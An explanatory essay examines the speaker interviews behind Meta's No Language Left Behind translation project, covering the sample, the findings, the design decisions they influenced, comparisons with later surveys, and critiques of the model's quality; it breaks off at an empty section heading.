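# Skyler Wang and the Interviews with Low-Resource Language Speakers for Meta's No Language Left Behind

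## Who ran the interviews, who was interviewed and how

In July 2022, Meta published No Language Left Behind (NLLB), a research project on machine translation, the translation of text by computer. Its main product, the model NLLB-200, translates among about 200 languages. *No Language Left Behind*, the paper that came with the model (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022), describes the project's interviews before its engineering. The team asked 44 native speakers of 36 languages what they hoped for from machine translation and what worried them about it. The sociologist Skyler Wang was one of the interviewers.

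A translation model learns from bitext, which is the same sentences in two languages. English, French, German and Russian have plenty of it. Most of the world's 7,000 or so languages have very little, and for many of them it consists mainly of Bible translations, according to *Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2024), the later version of the paper, published in *Nature*. The project counted a language as low-resource if it had fewer than a million publicly available example sentence translations, regardless of how many people speak it. Igbo and Bhojpuri each have tens of millions of speakers but are still low-resource by this definition, as are most of the languages on the project's list (150 of 204 entries, a few of them the same language in a second script).

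Widely available systems covered around 130 languages at the time. Meta AI's launch announcement described NLLB as an effort to bring good translation to "most of the world's languages", but it covered 200 out of 7,000. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) describe a successor from Meta that translates out of 1,600 languages and into about 1,200, though by their own standard it handles only about 400 well enough even when translating out of them.

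FLORES-200, the project's test set, consists of 3,001 sentences from Wikinews, Wikijunior and Wikivoyage, which human translators translated into every language on the list. BLEU scores how closely a machine translation matches a human one by counting the runs of one to four words they have in common, with a penalty for output that is too short. Higher scores are better. On a variant of BLEU, NLLB-200 averaged 24.0 over the 101 languages of an earlier test set, against 16.7 for the best previous system, which is the 44% improvement the team advertised. The team used interviews to learn whether speakers want machine translation and what they would use it for, which BLEU does not measure.

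### Wang, Youngblood and the team

In an October 2022 seminar talk, *From Human to Social-Centric Tech & AI*, Wang drew on the experience of doing sociological research for NLLB. Wang was then a doctoral candidate in sociology at the University of California, Berkeley, and a visiting sociologist at Meta AI. The dissertation was on a different subject, exchange between users in the sharing economy, but Wang's usual methods were interviews and fieldwork. Wang finished the doctorate in 2023 and, according to the staff page *Skyler Wang*, is now an assistant professor of sociology at McGill University, director of the Social-Centered AI lab and a research scientist at Handshake AI.

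Wang did not run the study alone and was probably not its main designer. In the 2022 paper's list of contributions, Wang is listed as having "helped design and conducted interview studies", and Al Youngblood, another member of the core team, as having "designed and conducted interview studies". If the difference in wording was deliberate, Youngblood was the main designer. Shannon Spruit advised on the ethics of building translation models. The acknowledgements also credit Kyle Johnson with help on "UXR studies" (user-experience research), which may well mean these interviews. The paper does not state how many of the 44 interviews each person conducted, or who analysed them. Later publicity can make the study seem like Wang's alone. Wang is the only researcher named in McGill Reporter's *No language left behind*, as one would expect when a university writes about its own professor.

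### How the interviews worked

Costa-jussà and colleagues started from Value Sensitive Design, a design method that begins with the values and interests of a technology's stakeholders, the people it will affect whether or not they use it. The researchers write only that the method inspired them and do not say which of its procedures they followed.

They then wrote a protocol for semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer works from prepared questions but can reorder them, skip some and follow up on whatever the other person brings up. This format suited a study that the team called exploratory because speakers could raise matters the researchers hadn't thought of, though a fixed questionnaire would have made the answers easier to count. The interviews covered how people use their languages, what value they see in translation technology and how they think developers should build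 it.

All the interviews took place by video call and lasted an hour and a half on average, or about 66 hours in total. The team recorded and transcribed two thirds of them, roughly 29, and two researchers took extensive notes on the other 15 or so. The team then coded the transcripts and notes, which in interview research means giving each passage a short label for its subject, such as fear of language loss or bad translations, and grouping the labels into themes. The team wanted the themes to "emerge" from the answers, so it presumably did not begin with a fixed list.

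This is a common and sensible method, and 44 long interviews is a respectable number for it. The interviews can show the range of things speakers care about, including some that engineers might not have guessed, but they can't show what share of Igbo speakers, or of speakers of low-resource languages in general, hold a particular view.

Notes keep the gist of an answer but lose most of its wording. The published account paraphrases the speakers throughout, so readers cannot compare an answer with its interpretation. It also does not report how many people did the coding, or whether two coders working separately arrived at the same labels, a common check on this sort of analysis.

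### Who the 44 speakers were

The speakers were between 23 and 58 years old. Of their 36 languages, 12 belong mainly to Africa, 8 to South America, 7 to Asia, 5 to North America and 4 to Europe. Most of the speakers were immigrants living in the United States and Europe. Seventeen were tech workers, which the authors call about a third, but it is 39%.

The study included 44 speakers of 36 languages, so at most eight languages had more than one speaker and at least 28 had only one, assuming each speaker was counted under a single language. One person can explain a great deal about a language and its situation, but can't show where its speakers disagree, for example between town and country or between old and young. The study therefore doesn't represent any language community, and a remark from "a Bhojpuri speaker" may be the only one about Bhojpuri that the team heard.

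The sample also matches the finished model poorly. Thirteen of the 36 languages belong to the Americas, yet the project's list has only five low-resource languages from there: Central Aymara, Ayacucho Quechua, Guarani, Haitian Creole and Papiamento. If the regional count is right, at least eight of the languages in the interviews are not in NLLB-200. The authors do not mention this. The model does include the Pacific languages Samoan, Fijian, Maori and Tok Pisin, but by the same count, no speaker of any of them was interviewed. More than a hundred of the low-resource languages on the list had no speaker in the study.

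The 2022 paper gives almost no detail on recruitment. Angela Fan, who led the project, was more candid in *No Language Left Behind*, a guest lecture for Stanford's CS25 course. Fan said that many of the speakers were immigrants to the US because they were the "easiest kind of cohort to recruit". Social scientists call this a convenience sample. It is common and acceptable in exploratory work, but it means that ease of access strongly influenced who was interviewed. Fan also placed the speakers "across North America", while the paper places them in the US and Europe, though Fan may have been speaking loosely.

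### The authors' defence of the sample

Costa-jussà and colleagues concede that immigrants may not fully capture the feelings of people at home, but they give two reasons to trust the immigrants' accounts.

One argument for interviewing migrants is that they have met more criticism of technology. The team cites research suggesting that people in technologically less developed countries tend to view technology more hopefully, and argues that life abroad gave the interviewees "a more balanced outlook". This is at least as much a weakness of the sample as a strength. If people at home are more hopeful, the team heard more worry than it would have heard there, and perhaps different wishes too. Somebody who has moved to California may be better at criticizing translation software as a result, but less able to tell the team what people in rural Ethiopia want from it.

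The other reason is that migrants keep up with home. Migration scholars describe ties that continue across borders through phones and social media, and the authors report "strong evidence" of this in the interviews, though they include none of it. The claim is plausible, and Wang knew the subject. The publications on the McGill University page include a 2022 article on how international students change the sexual attitudes of people who stay behind. But its title implies that the two groups had come to think differently. Phone calls also convey news, opinions and affection for the language much better than they convey the experience of a slow connection or of a school that teaches in a language the children barely know. Many of the interviewees spoke fluent English, so they could use most of the web without translation, unlike relatives who speak only the home language. The defence therefore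 holds up fairly well on identity and culture but is weak on daily need.

The researchers grant that tech workers, as insiders, lean towards optimism. They reply that closeness to technology could also make people reflective about its faults, and they note that many participants were as keen to stress risks as benefits. But that evidence covers all the participants, and the concern was about the 17 tech workers. Saying whether their answers differed from those of the other 27 participants would have been more useful than this argument, but the researchers report no such comparison. They also don't say how many of the 17 were immigrants or whether any worked at Meta, which matters because an employee may hesitate to criticise the company's project to its own researchers.

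Neither defence applies to the people whom video interviews exclude. Anyone without a usable internet connection could not take part, and the oldest participant was 58.

### What the team did not report

The account of the study does not say when the interviews took place, whether the speakers were paid, how they gave consent or whether an ethics board reviewed the plan. It does not include the question guide or a list of the 36 languages, though it mentions an Igbo, a Moroccan Arabic, a Bhojpuri and a Tigrinya speaker. It also leaves out which language the interviewers used and how many of the speakers were women. It describes how common each theme was with phrases such as "almost all", "more than half", "many" and "a few", without counts. These omissions are not evidence that the team skipped consent or treated anyone badly, but they leave outsiders unable to check.

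The paper's closing section mentions "long-term in-depth interview and fieldwork studies" with speakers, but the study described in the paper consists of remote interviews, with no fieldwork. The 2024 *Nature* article doesn't resolve this discrepancy, since its main text leaves out the interviews. Its title also omits the words "human-centered".

Fuller reporting doesn't have to take much space. For *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (2023), a study half the size, researchers surveyed 22 language activists, teachers and community leaders from the Americas, then interviewed two people one to one, a Mixe activist and a Chatino linguist. The paper names all 12 communities, describes the opening questions, and says the researchers collected no names, genders or ages. It gives less information about the individuals than Meta's team gave about its 44 interviewees,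 but far more about which communities they came from.

The missing dates are the gap in the NLLB account that makes it hardest to trace the speakers' influence. Fan told the Stanford class that the project started with the interviews, and the 2022 abstract has the same order. But Fan also said the project started from an ambition to double the number of languages that translation systems covered, which was then about a hundred. Without dates, nobody outside the team can tell which decisions were still open when the speakers gave their views.

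## What the speakers said, and what later studies of speakers found

Almost all of the 44 speakers said their native language was foundational to their identity, even though many also spoke fluent English. Costa-jussà and colleagues report the rest of the answers in about three pages and mix the speakers' remarks with other scholars' theories and their own conclusions, so readers need some care to tell these apart.

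Wang also worked on a later Meta paper about speech translation, which gives some counts of the kind the NLLB account lacks. *Seamless* (Barrault, Chung and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 34 Mandarin- and Spanish-speaking immigrants to the US and quotes several of them. Of the 34, 29 wanted speech translation to preserve a speaker's tone and vocal style. Similar counts in the NLLB account would have shown whether "many" speakers meant 15 people or 35.

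### What they needed

Speakers across the whole group complained about quality, and many said that poor, unreliable results were the main reason they seldom used translation systems or had given up on them. A Bhojpuri speaker said that running a sentence through a commercial system and then correcting it took longer than translating it by hand. Another speaker said she didn't want perfection, only reasonably usable translation to and from her language. These remarks suggest that a system doesn't help someone who can translate unaided until correcting its output takes less time than starting from scratch. A higher BLEU score doesn't show whether a system has reached that point.

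The authors conclude that including a language is an important first step but that safe, good translation matters most, which fits the speakers' complaints. However, most of the interviewees said that existing systems already supported their languages, and people who have coverage will complain about quality. Somebody whose language no system supports might well prefer a bad translator to none. The interviews are therefore better evidence about languages that Google or Microsoft had already added and served badly than about the unsupported languages that NLLB was to add. A few speakers also said that inclusion in a commercial service made them feel seen, so coverage seems to have some value even before the translations are good.

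Coverage was incomplete for a smaller group of speakers because their languages have several varieties or scripts. A Moroccan Arabic speaker said that fully supporting Arabic means accounting for its different varieties, so that developers don't end up favouring one over another. Costa-jussà and colleagues extend this concern to languages with two scripts, such as Banjar and Kanuri, and warn that making the best-resourced variety the default would misrepresent cultures and deepen inequality between languages. This extension is probably their own, since they don't attribute it to any speaker.

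Speakers "across the board" also wanted the team to be transparent, according to the project's list of guiding principles, which is separate from the findings. The list gives no example, so it is hard to know whether they meant open code, openness about where the training data came from, or honesty about mistakes.

### What they feared

More than half of the speakers worried that many of their languages would become endangered without sustained effort. The authors group the explanations into cultural and economic ones.

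A few speakers said that Western dominance puts heavy pressure on local media. Most of the rest of the cultural argument comes from the authors. Citing cultural theory, they write that long exposure to YouTube and Facebook leads people to favour high-resource languages and Western ideas, and that books and films in other languages could lose their audiences. This may well be right, but the account doesn't show that any speaker made the whole argument.

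The economic explanation draws more directly on the interviews. Many speakers believed that promoting English, which people in developing countries often see as a way to better jobs and higher status, could push native languages to the edge of public life. The authors, rather than the speakers, called this view "zero-sum" and tied it to the West's demand for knowledge workers.

Translation software can address these causes only in part. It lets people read English web pages without learning English, but it will not stop employers from wanting staff with good English, and text translation does not produce films in Igbo.

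A few speakers also said that carelessly built systems had sometimes produced toxic or crude translations of their languages, which further weakened their trust. Most agreed that people with technical skills would gain more from translation than people without them, and one woman suggested that the young would gain more than the old. During the COVID-19 pandemic, she said, older people in places without trustworthy local institutions depended on relatives who were better with technology for timely translations of international health advice.

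The authors add that technically skilled people would also be better able to resist the misinformation and online scams that could follow translation into low-resource languages. They don't make clear whether a speaker raised this or they inferred it. The risk grows as translation improves, since fluent machine translation also helps scammers write convincing messages in Tigrinya.

### What they hoped for

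Wikipedia came up repeatedly. An Igbo speaker said that better translation would let more people produce cultural knowledge in Igbo, and that Wikipedia could help others learn about Igbo history and practices. Another speaker said that people have more reason to write articles about their culture if outsiders can read them in translation. The authors conclude from these remarks that translation could disrupt a Western-centred flow of knowledge, and that supporting Wikipedia would greatly increase the project's effect.

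Later research makes this hope look harder to fulfil. *Low-resourced Languages and Online Knowledge Repositories* (Nigatu, Canny and Chasins, 2024) analysed forum discussions among experienced Wikipedia contributors in three Ethiopian languages, Afan Oromo, Amharic and Tigrinya, and studied 14 novices trying to contribute. Errors by translation systems and spellcheckers wasted contributors' time, much as the Bhojpuri speaker had said. But contributors also struggled to find sources in their own languages to cite, which better translation wouldn't fix. Tigrinya, with 6.7 million speakers, had no active Wikipedia editors. The Amharic edition had about 15,000 articles, but thousands were stubs for individual calendar years, and its main page carried an article about the Big Mac, although Ethiopia has no McDonald's. Machine translation could easily add more articles of this sort, and Wikipedia's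 guidance calls it "worse than nothing" to leave an unedited machine translation as an article.

Speakers also hoped translation would help with education and work. A Tigrinya speaker noted that fewer than 20% of people in Ethiopia have internet access, and that the lack of good translation further limits what those people can get from it. The speaker called language an entrenched barrier to schooling and jobs, and many other speakers from Africa said similar things. The paper contrasts this with richer communities, where translation mainly helps people travel or learn languages.

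One speaker thought that if translation systems included more low-resource languages, the added visibility might lead local institutions to take those languages seriously and spend more on preserving or teaching them. This idea appears prominently near the end of the paper's findings, but it is one person's prediction.

### Would speakers put translation first?

The NLLB interviews were about translation, so they can't show whether speakers would have preferred another tool, but surveys that list several tools can. For *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?*, Al Kautsar, Susanto and colleagues (2025) collected 811 valid online responses from speakers of 70 languages in 35 of Indonesia's 38 provinces. Respondents rated how important six tools were for their regional languages. The researchers gave three points for "very important", two for "important", one for "not very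 important" and none for "not important", then divided each tool's total by the maximum possible, so a score of 1 would mean that everyone had chosen "very important".

Information retrieval, mainly search engines that work in regional languages, came first with 0.860. Translation came second with 0.771, and grammar checkers, speech tools and digital assistants all scored between 0.66 and 0.70. Translation's exact score deserves some caution because the researchers measured it differently. Respondents ticked the kinds of translation they found important, and the researchers counted three or more ticks as "very important", even if the person didn't feel strongly about any of them. Still, the survey broadly supports what the NLLB speakers said, since people in a country with more than 700 languages wanted tools to get them across language barriers.

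The Indonesians had different worries. While 93% were excited about AI, 36% were concerned about it. Concern was more common among those who believed current AI has privacy problems (45%) than among those who believed it has none (27%), and awareness of bias made a smaller difference. About 11% opposed using public text or audio to build tools for regional languages. The NLLB speakers' reported fears do not include privacy. Perhaps nobody brought it up in 2022 or earlier, but Al Kautsar and colleagues asked about it directly, and when asked, people often express concerns they wouldn't have volunteered.

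The survey also gives some reason to doubt that technology will rescue declining languages. Speakers of endangered languages were keener than average on every tool, but the 17 respondents whose languages were nearly extinct were much less keen on most of them, scoring translation 21% below the overall figure. Seventeen people are too few to rely on, but an Indonesian official gave the researchers a similar example. The remaining speakers of Beilel, five pairs of siblings who barely understand it, had declined government help to revive the language because they no longer saw a use for it.

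Some groups in earlier surveys wanted other tools more than translation. For *What a Creole Wants, What a Creole Needs* (2022), Lent, Ogueji and colleagues consulted experts and surveyed 37 speakers of creoles, languages that typically grew out of close contact between several others. Speech technology was the most popular choice overall, partly because many creoles are almost entirely spoken, though speakers of many creoles also wanted translation. People's answers on whether their language needed technology at all ranged from "Yes!" to "Why would you waste time doing that?!" Demand depended a lot on how well a community knew the local prestige language. It was high in Haiti, where few people speak French. Speakers of Hawaiian Pidgin, nearly all of whom know English well, had trouble thinking of a use for separate tools.

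The findings for German dialects resemble the Hawaiian case. In *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (2024), Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages. Digital assistants that understand dialect were the most popular tool, with 71% in favour. Support for translation ranged from 52% for dialect into Standard German to 25% for dialect into a foreign language, and 59% opposed spellcheckers. Some respondents worried that software would get their dialect wrong or replace their local forms with an arbitrary standard, which is close to the Moroccan Arabic speaker's complaint. According to *Versteasch du mi?* (2026), a study of the German spoken in South Tyrol in northern Italy, speakers there will probably just use Standard German with language technology.

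On this pattern, the NLLB interviewees fluent in English should have had little use for translation. Yet they wanted it, and many of the benefits they described would go to other people: relatives, students, or outsiders curious about the culture. Blaschke and colleagues considered asking respondents separately whether a tool would be useful and whether they would use it themselves, to distinguish personal needs from the perceived needs of the community. They dropped the second question to keep the survey short, but it would have been a good one for Meta's interviewers to ask.

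### What people actually translate

Server logs avoid this problem because they record what people do. In *Low-resource Machine Translation* (2025), Merx, Correia and colleagues examined 100,000 requests made between March and August 2024 to a volunteer-run translation service for Tetun, the most widely spoken language in Timor-Leste. People translated into Tetun in 70.6% of the requests, most often from English. By word count, 55.9% of the text was educational or research material, and science and health were the most common topics. Most users were on phones. Requests peaked on evenings before school days and fell during holidays, so Merx and colleagues infer that many users were students doing homework.

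This is good evidence for the Tigrinya speaker's point about education and some evidence for the prediction that the young would benefit most, but it is weaker evidence for the hope about Wikipedia. When people translated out of Tetun, nearly half of the text concerned daily life and personal experiences, which looks more like messages than articles about Timorese culture. The preferred direction also varies between countries. Indonesian respondents most often asked for translation from their regional languages into Indonesian. One likely reason is that 94% of Indonesians already understand Indonesian, while Timorese students have to use textbooks in languages they know less well.

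The logs also have limits. A language model sorted the texts by topic and source, and its labels agreed only fairly well with a hand-labelled sample of 100. More importantly, logs contain only the requests that people bother to make. They would show that the Bhojpuri speaker made a few requests and then stopped, but not that correcting the output had taken too long. An interviewer can ask why someone stopped, while surveys are less good at finding out reasons, even with comment boxes. Blaschke and colleagues point out that their scale ran from "useful" to "not useful", so they couldn't tell whether people who rejected a tool thought it harmful or just boring.

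But interviewees may not mention habits that seem too ordinary to bring up. Half of the Tetun requests were eight words or fewer, so Merx and colleagues recommend testing translation systems on very short texts. The reported NLLB interviews include no similar finding. Logs and large surveys also give developers numbers, which they need when choosing between, say, better medical vocabulary and a second script.

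The other methods miss people who are offline, as Meta's video calls did. The Indonesian researchers used an online form, Lent and colleagues recruited through Twitter and Reddit, and server logs only record people who connect to the server. By the Tigrinya speaker's own figure, more than 80% of people in the country they described could not have taken part.

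## How the interviews shaped the project, and whether it met the speakers' demands

Costa-jussà and colleagues set out four guiding principles for NLLB right after the interview findings. The team would put the needs of underserved communities first, release its work openly, draw on several disciplines, and be reflexive, which meant examining its own judgments and documenting how it reached its decisions. They write that they combined what they heard in the interviews with good practice from the literature on responsible AI, but they don't specify which principles came from which source. They support openness by citing the speakers' call for transparency. For interdisciplinary work, they cite one speaker's remark that machine translation is a human matter and not just a coding problem, but they cite no speaker for reflexivity.

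Principles this broad rule out very little, since any team would say that it cares about underserved communities. The project's decisions are better evidence of the speakers' influence. The authors cited the speakers as a reason for some decisions, while others are only consistent with something a speaker said.

### Decisions the team linked to the speakers

The mixed team is the hardest choice to credit to the interviews. A speaker recommended one, but the team was already at least partly mixed by then, because Wang, a sociologist, had helped design the interviews.

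Open release is harder to judge. The authors write that they decided on it "early on", both for transparency and to save other researchers from repeating the work. They would probably have done it for the second reason even without the interviews. The release also serves researchers much more than speakers, since someone who wants to translate a letter into Bhojpuri can't do much with a downloaded model. It includes the test set, the training scripts and models with 600 million to 54.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The licence forbids commercial use, and according to its fact sheet, the model is for research and not meant for production use or for medical or legal texts. The authors concede that open release doesn't give everyone equal access, because many researchers lack the computing power to run the models, and they planned toolkits and grants for poorer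 labs.

The team started with the 101 languages in an earlier test set, FLORES-101. To extend the list, it first considered every language with a Wikipedia, citing the interview section as justification. It then asked native speakers for lists of languages in their regions, especially in Africa, and looked at existing datasets and numbers of speakers. This produced more than 250 candidates, which the team cut to about 210. It dropped languages with very few speakers because it had no plan for learning what those communities needed or how it might harm them. It also dropped many languages that are mainly oral or have no written standard. These cuts may explain why so many of the American languages in the interviews are missing from the model.

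The interviews gave the team a good reason to start from Wikipedia, but the team might well have started there anyway. FLORES-101 already consisted of sentences from Wikipedia's sister sites, and Wikipedia is an obvious place to look for text in small languages.

The link to the interviews is more convincing for the separate translation models that the team built for Wikipedia's Content Translation tool, which editors use to draft a translation of an article. The team introduces this work by saying that access to online information was a common theme in the interviews. They adapted a mid-sized model to Wikipedia text, then used its output to train a smaller one that could translate on demand. It translates from English, French and Spanish into 25 languages, including Igbo and Tigrinya. The interviews gave the team a reason to build the models, but the team chose the languages based on gaps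 in Wikipedia, picking those that the tool did not support or translated badly, or in which editors deleted many of the translated articles.

The Wikipedia model can't translate out of Igbo or Tigrinya, so it suits the Igbo speaker's hope for more knowledge in Igbo but not the other speaker's hope that outsiders would read about their culture. NLLB-200 itself translates in both directions.

If the interviews directly influenced any part of the project, it was most likely a small decision about which translation directions to test. Professional translators rated the model in 51 directions (English to Igbo and Igbo to English count as two). The authors write that these represent many everyday needs that speakers had described, which the team could hardly have learned from a dataset. Eighteen of the directions did not involve English, which is unusual because the field mostly tests translation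 into and out of English. The authors don't say which needs led to which directions.

### Decisions that only match what speakers said

NLLB-200 covers Modern Standard Arabic and eight regional varieties of Arabic, including Moroccan, and it covers several languages in two scripts. This is close to what the Moroccan Arabic speaker had asked for. The authors also argue against favouring one script, and their argument is nearly the same as the one in the interview findings. But they don't mention the interviews here, and the team's linguists could have reached the same view without them.

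The rating method also fits the interviews. Raters compared each sentence with its translation on a five-point scale that puts meaning well above fluency. A 3 means the two are mostly equivalent, and a 4 means the translation is a paraphrase with no major difference in meaning. One speaker had wanted a reasonably usable tool, and the authors also use the word "usable" to describe what the scale measures. But the reasons they give for using the scale are technical. Translations into and out of low-resource languages are usually weaker, so preserving the meaning matters more than polish, and raters agree with one another more often on this scale.

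The work on toxicity falls between the two groups. The team compiled lists of offensive words for all its languages to detect "added toxicity", meaning offensive words in a translation that have no counterpart in the original. Like the few speakers who had complained of toxic translations, the authors warn that added toxicity could make users lose trust. They say they started with toxicity because it contributes to harmful internet content, and they cross-reference the whole interview section, but they don't say that the speakers prompted the work.

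This sorting is not conclusive. An interview may have influenced a decision without anyone recording it, since colleagues talk to each other. It is also easy to add a sentence about speakers afterwards to a paper with "human-centered" in its title, so such a sentence doesn't prove that the interviews influenced a decision.

### The risks the team admitted

Near the end of the 2022 paper, Costa-jussà and colleagues discuss how translation could harm the people it is meant to help. They say a group that becomes more visible online may attract surveillance and censorship. They also discuss the scams, misinformation and skills gap from the interview findings, and add hate speech and a widening gap between communities with good and poor internet access. None of the reported interview answers mentions surveillance, so the authors probably took that risk from the literature they cite.

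They propose only limited remedies. They hope others will use NLLB to build detectors for hate speech and phishing in more languages, and they call for long-term investment in online literacy without saying who would pay for it.

They also expect later projects to meet more communities that resist letting technology companies with few ties to them profit from their languages. They propose to respond with reflexivity and good relationships with local institutions. They treat refusal as mostly a future problem, although NLLB-200 already covered 202 entries on the project's list and much of its training text came from public web pages. The discussion includes no procedure for a community to decline, and a refusal after release would achieve little because anyone can keep a copy of the model. The interviews were also a poor way to find objectors, since people who distrust Meta are less likely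 to agree to a 90-minute interview with its researchers.

### Varieties, scripts and offensive words

Two entries on the list of 204, Standard Arabic in Latin letters and Minangkabau in Arabic script, had no training data, so the team left them out of the model.

For languages with two scripts, the team tested whether NLLB-200 could convert text from one to the other. It measured the character error rate, which is the number of corrections needed per character of correct text. NLLB-200 had an error rate of 0.41 when converting Banjar from Arabic to Latin script. The best method, a small purpose-built model combined with simple replacement rules, had an error rate of 0.20. The gap was wider for Acehnese (0.54 against 0.25) and for Tamasheq written in Tifinagh (0.66 against 0.22).

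NLLB-200 was at a disadvantage in this test because it had to restore vowels that Arabic script often omits, and because a translation model may choose a different word with the same meaning, which counts as an error here. The figures therefore don't show that its translations into Banjar are bad, only that people who write in one script can't rely on it to read what their neighbours write in the other.

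The results for Arabic are mixed. Averaged over seven forms of the language, NLLB-200 scored much higher than a smaller model built for Arabic when translating into English, with 44.4 against 34.1 on the team's variant of BLEU. But the smaller model scored higher when translating into Arabic, by 32.0 to 29.5 from English and 31.8 to 21.1 from French.

The team's figures give some support to the Moroccan Arabic speaker's worry about favouritism, though the team left Moroccan out of the comparison. In human translations into South Levantine Arabic, 42% of the words in an average sentence did not occur in the Standard Arabic version. When NLLB-200 translated from English into both varieties, the share was only 25%. For Egyptian, it fell from 37% to 28%, so the model's output in both dialects was closer to Standard Arabic than the human translations were. The share rose for four other varieties,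 but translators had made those test sets by adapting the Standard Arabic text, so the human versions were already unusually close to it.

The team's detector for offensive translations was weak outside English. In a test on online comments, it caught 71% of the toxic ones in English but only 23% on average in translated versions, even though that average covers only languages that NLLB-200 translates fairly well. It flagged possible added toxicity in 0.8% of sentences translated out of English and 0.27% of those translated into it. Some of these were surely false alarms, and the detector must have missed other cases. One translation from Northern Kurdish turned a dinosaur's claw into its penis, which illustrates why speakers mind such errors.

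The team also tried removing training pairs in which one side had at least two more offensive items than the other. Costa-jussà and colleagues report in *Nature* that, in tests on ten translation directions, a filtering process that included this step discarded about 30% of the pairs, raised quality by 5% and cut added toxicity by 5%. This was a useful but small step towards the safe translation that speakers wanted.

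### Was the quality good enough?

The *Nature* article gives ratings for 55 translation directions, which averaged 4.26 out of 5. Of these, 38 scored above 4, which the authors call high quality, and nearly all scored above 3, their threshold for an acceptable translation. This is a good result, and the speaker who wanted something reasonably usable might well have been satisfied if her language was among those tested.

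However, the ratings cover a tiny share of the model's roughly 40,000 directions, and all the sentences came from Wikimedia sites. A direction can also have a high average even though many individual translations are poor, as happened when raters scored an earlier version that covered 125 languages. And the scores are for the largest model, which few people can afford to run. It averaged 4.22 in the 2022 test of 51 directions, while a model with 3.3 billion parameters averaged 3.66.

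Most interviewees already had a commercial system for their language, so it mattered to them whether NLLB-200 was better. The team compared it with Google Translate on 102 low-resource directions, using a score that counts matching runs of characters as well as words. NLLB-200 scored 3.3 points higher when translating into English but 2.1 points lower when translating out of it. The team calls the comparison approximate because little is known about how Google's system works. Still, it suggests that Google remained slightly better for people who wanted to read English material in their own language, if Google supported that language.

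### The challenge from African developers

In its launch announcement, Meta promised "high-quality results" for 55 African languages. Hadgu, Azunre and Gebru (2023), in *Combating Harmful Hype in Natural Language Processing*, examined the data for three of these languages and the model's translations for a fourth, and concluded that Meta had not tested enough to make that claim.

Their strongest finding about the data is that some of the Amharic text appears to be machine-translated. About half of the Amharic sentences in the Amharic–English training data came with a web address. Of these, 20% came from just eight sites, including a marketing site hosted in the United States and a news site hosted in Turkey. Hadgu and colleagues found no human-written Amharic on any of the eight, so they infer that the text came from systems such as Google Translate. That would be roughly a tenth of all the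 Amharic sentences, and the rest may include more. A model that learns from such text will tend to reproduce another system's mistakes. However, only 1.2% of the Amharic sentences were in the wrong language. The highest rate was 3.2%, for Afaan Oromo, which is still respectable for text collected automatically from the web.

Their evidence against the test set, FLORES-200, is weaker. They give five pairs in which the English exactly matches Google's translation of the Amharic, and suspect that the translators had used Google. But the English sentences are the originals, so the match shows only that Google could recover them from the Amharic, which might happen whether the Amharic came from Google or from a person translating very literally. Hadgu and colleagues say they can't be certain and had not yet measured how common such pairs are. Their other complaint, that the test set is full of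 names like Trafalgar Square and Harvard Law School and has almost none that matter locally, is easier to accept. A good score on such sentences is weak evidence of how well the model would translate an article on Ethiopian history.

Hadgu and colleagues then tested translation between English and Twi, a language of Ghana. NLLB-200 has two settings for it, "Akan" for the Asante dialect and "Twi" for the Akuapem dialect. They object that both dialects are Twi and both belong to the Akan people. Meta's list does name the dialects in a separate column, but the labels are still confusing, and any Twi speaker who read the list would probably have noticed. The table compares NLLB-200's BLEU scores with those of Google and Khaya, a local system.

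| System | English to Twi, everyday speech | English to Twi, news | Twi to English, everyday speech | Twi to English, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khaya | 15.2 | 8.47 | 29.7 | 8.30 |
| Google | 15.6 | 8.62 | 28.0 | 18.4 |
| NLLB, "Akan" setting | 1.71 | 6.10 | 6.90 | 10.3 |
| NLLB, "Twi" setting | 8.12 | 7.02 | 2.95 | 8.38 |

NLLB did very badly on everyday speech. The sentences were mostly Asante Twi, yet the setting meant for Asante scored only 1.71 when translating into Twi. On news, NLLB was much closer to the other systems, and both of its settings beat Khaya, narrowly or clearly, when translating into English.

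There is reason for caution because Hadgu works at Lesan AI and Azunre at Ghana NLP, which makes Khaya, and both organisations build competing translation systems. Azunre also helped create the dataset that the everyday sentences came from, so Khaya may have had an advantage on them. But Google had no such connection, and it beat Khaya in three of the four tests and came close in the other, so it is unlikely that the test was simply biased towards Khaya. Google's performance also weakens the wider argument that small local developers serve their languages better than big companies do, at least for Twi.

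Hadgu and colleagues also used the smallest model, with 600 million parameters, because it was similar in size to Google's. The full NLLB-200 would presumably have done better. But in Meta's own tests, shrinking the model lowered the score by only about four points out of 40 on translation from English into the languages with the least data, so size alone probably doesn't explain a score of 1.71. The small model is also the easiest for a school or local developer to run.

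The Twi result shows that a model can translate news tolerably but fail on ordinary speech in the same language. Speakers who wanted a dependable tool would have needed to know that, and Meta didn't warn them in its announcement. The result doesn't refute the good ratings in *Nature*, which are for a much larger model, other kinds of sentences and mostly other languages.

### The *Nature* version and Wikipedia

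The team left the interviews out of the main text of the June 2024 *Nature* version, along with the reasons drawn from them. Costa-jussà and colleagues no longer tie the 55 translation directions chosen for human rating to speakers' everyday needs, and call them only "a sample". In 2022, the team used the phrase "bidirectional learning" to sum up one speaker's point about outsiders reading Wikipedia articles. The *Nature* conclusion presents it as a benefit the team expects, without attributing the idea to a speaker. The article's limited space may explain the change.

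The conclusion contains new evidence relevant to the speakers' hopes for Wikipedia. Four months after the launch, NLLB-200 was the third most used translation engine among Wikipedia editors and accounted for 3.8% of all published translations. Editors had deleted 0.13% of the articles translated with it, the lowest share for any engine. It also had the highest share of translations in which editors changed less than 10% of the text.

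People were clearly using the system, which isn't true of many research models. The other two figures are harder to interpret. An editor who changes little may have received a good draft or may not have read it carefully. A low deletion rate may mean that the articles are good or that nobody is checking them. Nigatu and colleagues later found that the Tigrinya edition had no active editors. Four months is also a short time for someone to notice a bad article in a small Wikipedia. To answer the Bhojpuri speaker's complaint, Wikipedia would have to compare how long editors take to correct a machine draft and to translate the same article by hand.

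## How interviewing as a form of participation has been judged

In the October 2022 talk, three months after Meta released NLLB-200, Wang argued that human-centered design was not enough. Wang called for "social-centric" technology, whose developers would pay more attention to communities, group relations, culture and institutions. Wang used NLLB as the main example, describing the team's approach as "community-based" and discussing its strengths and limitations.

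### Wang's social-centered argument

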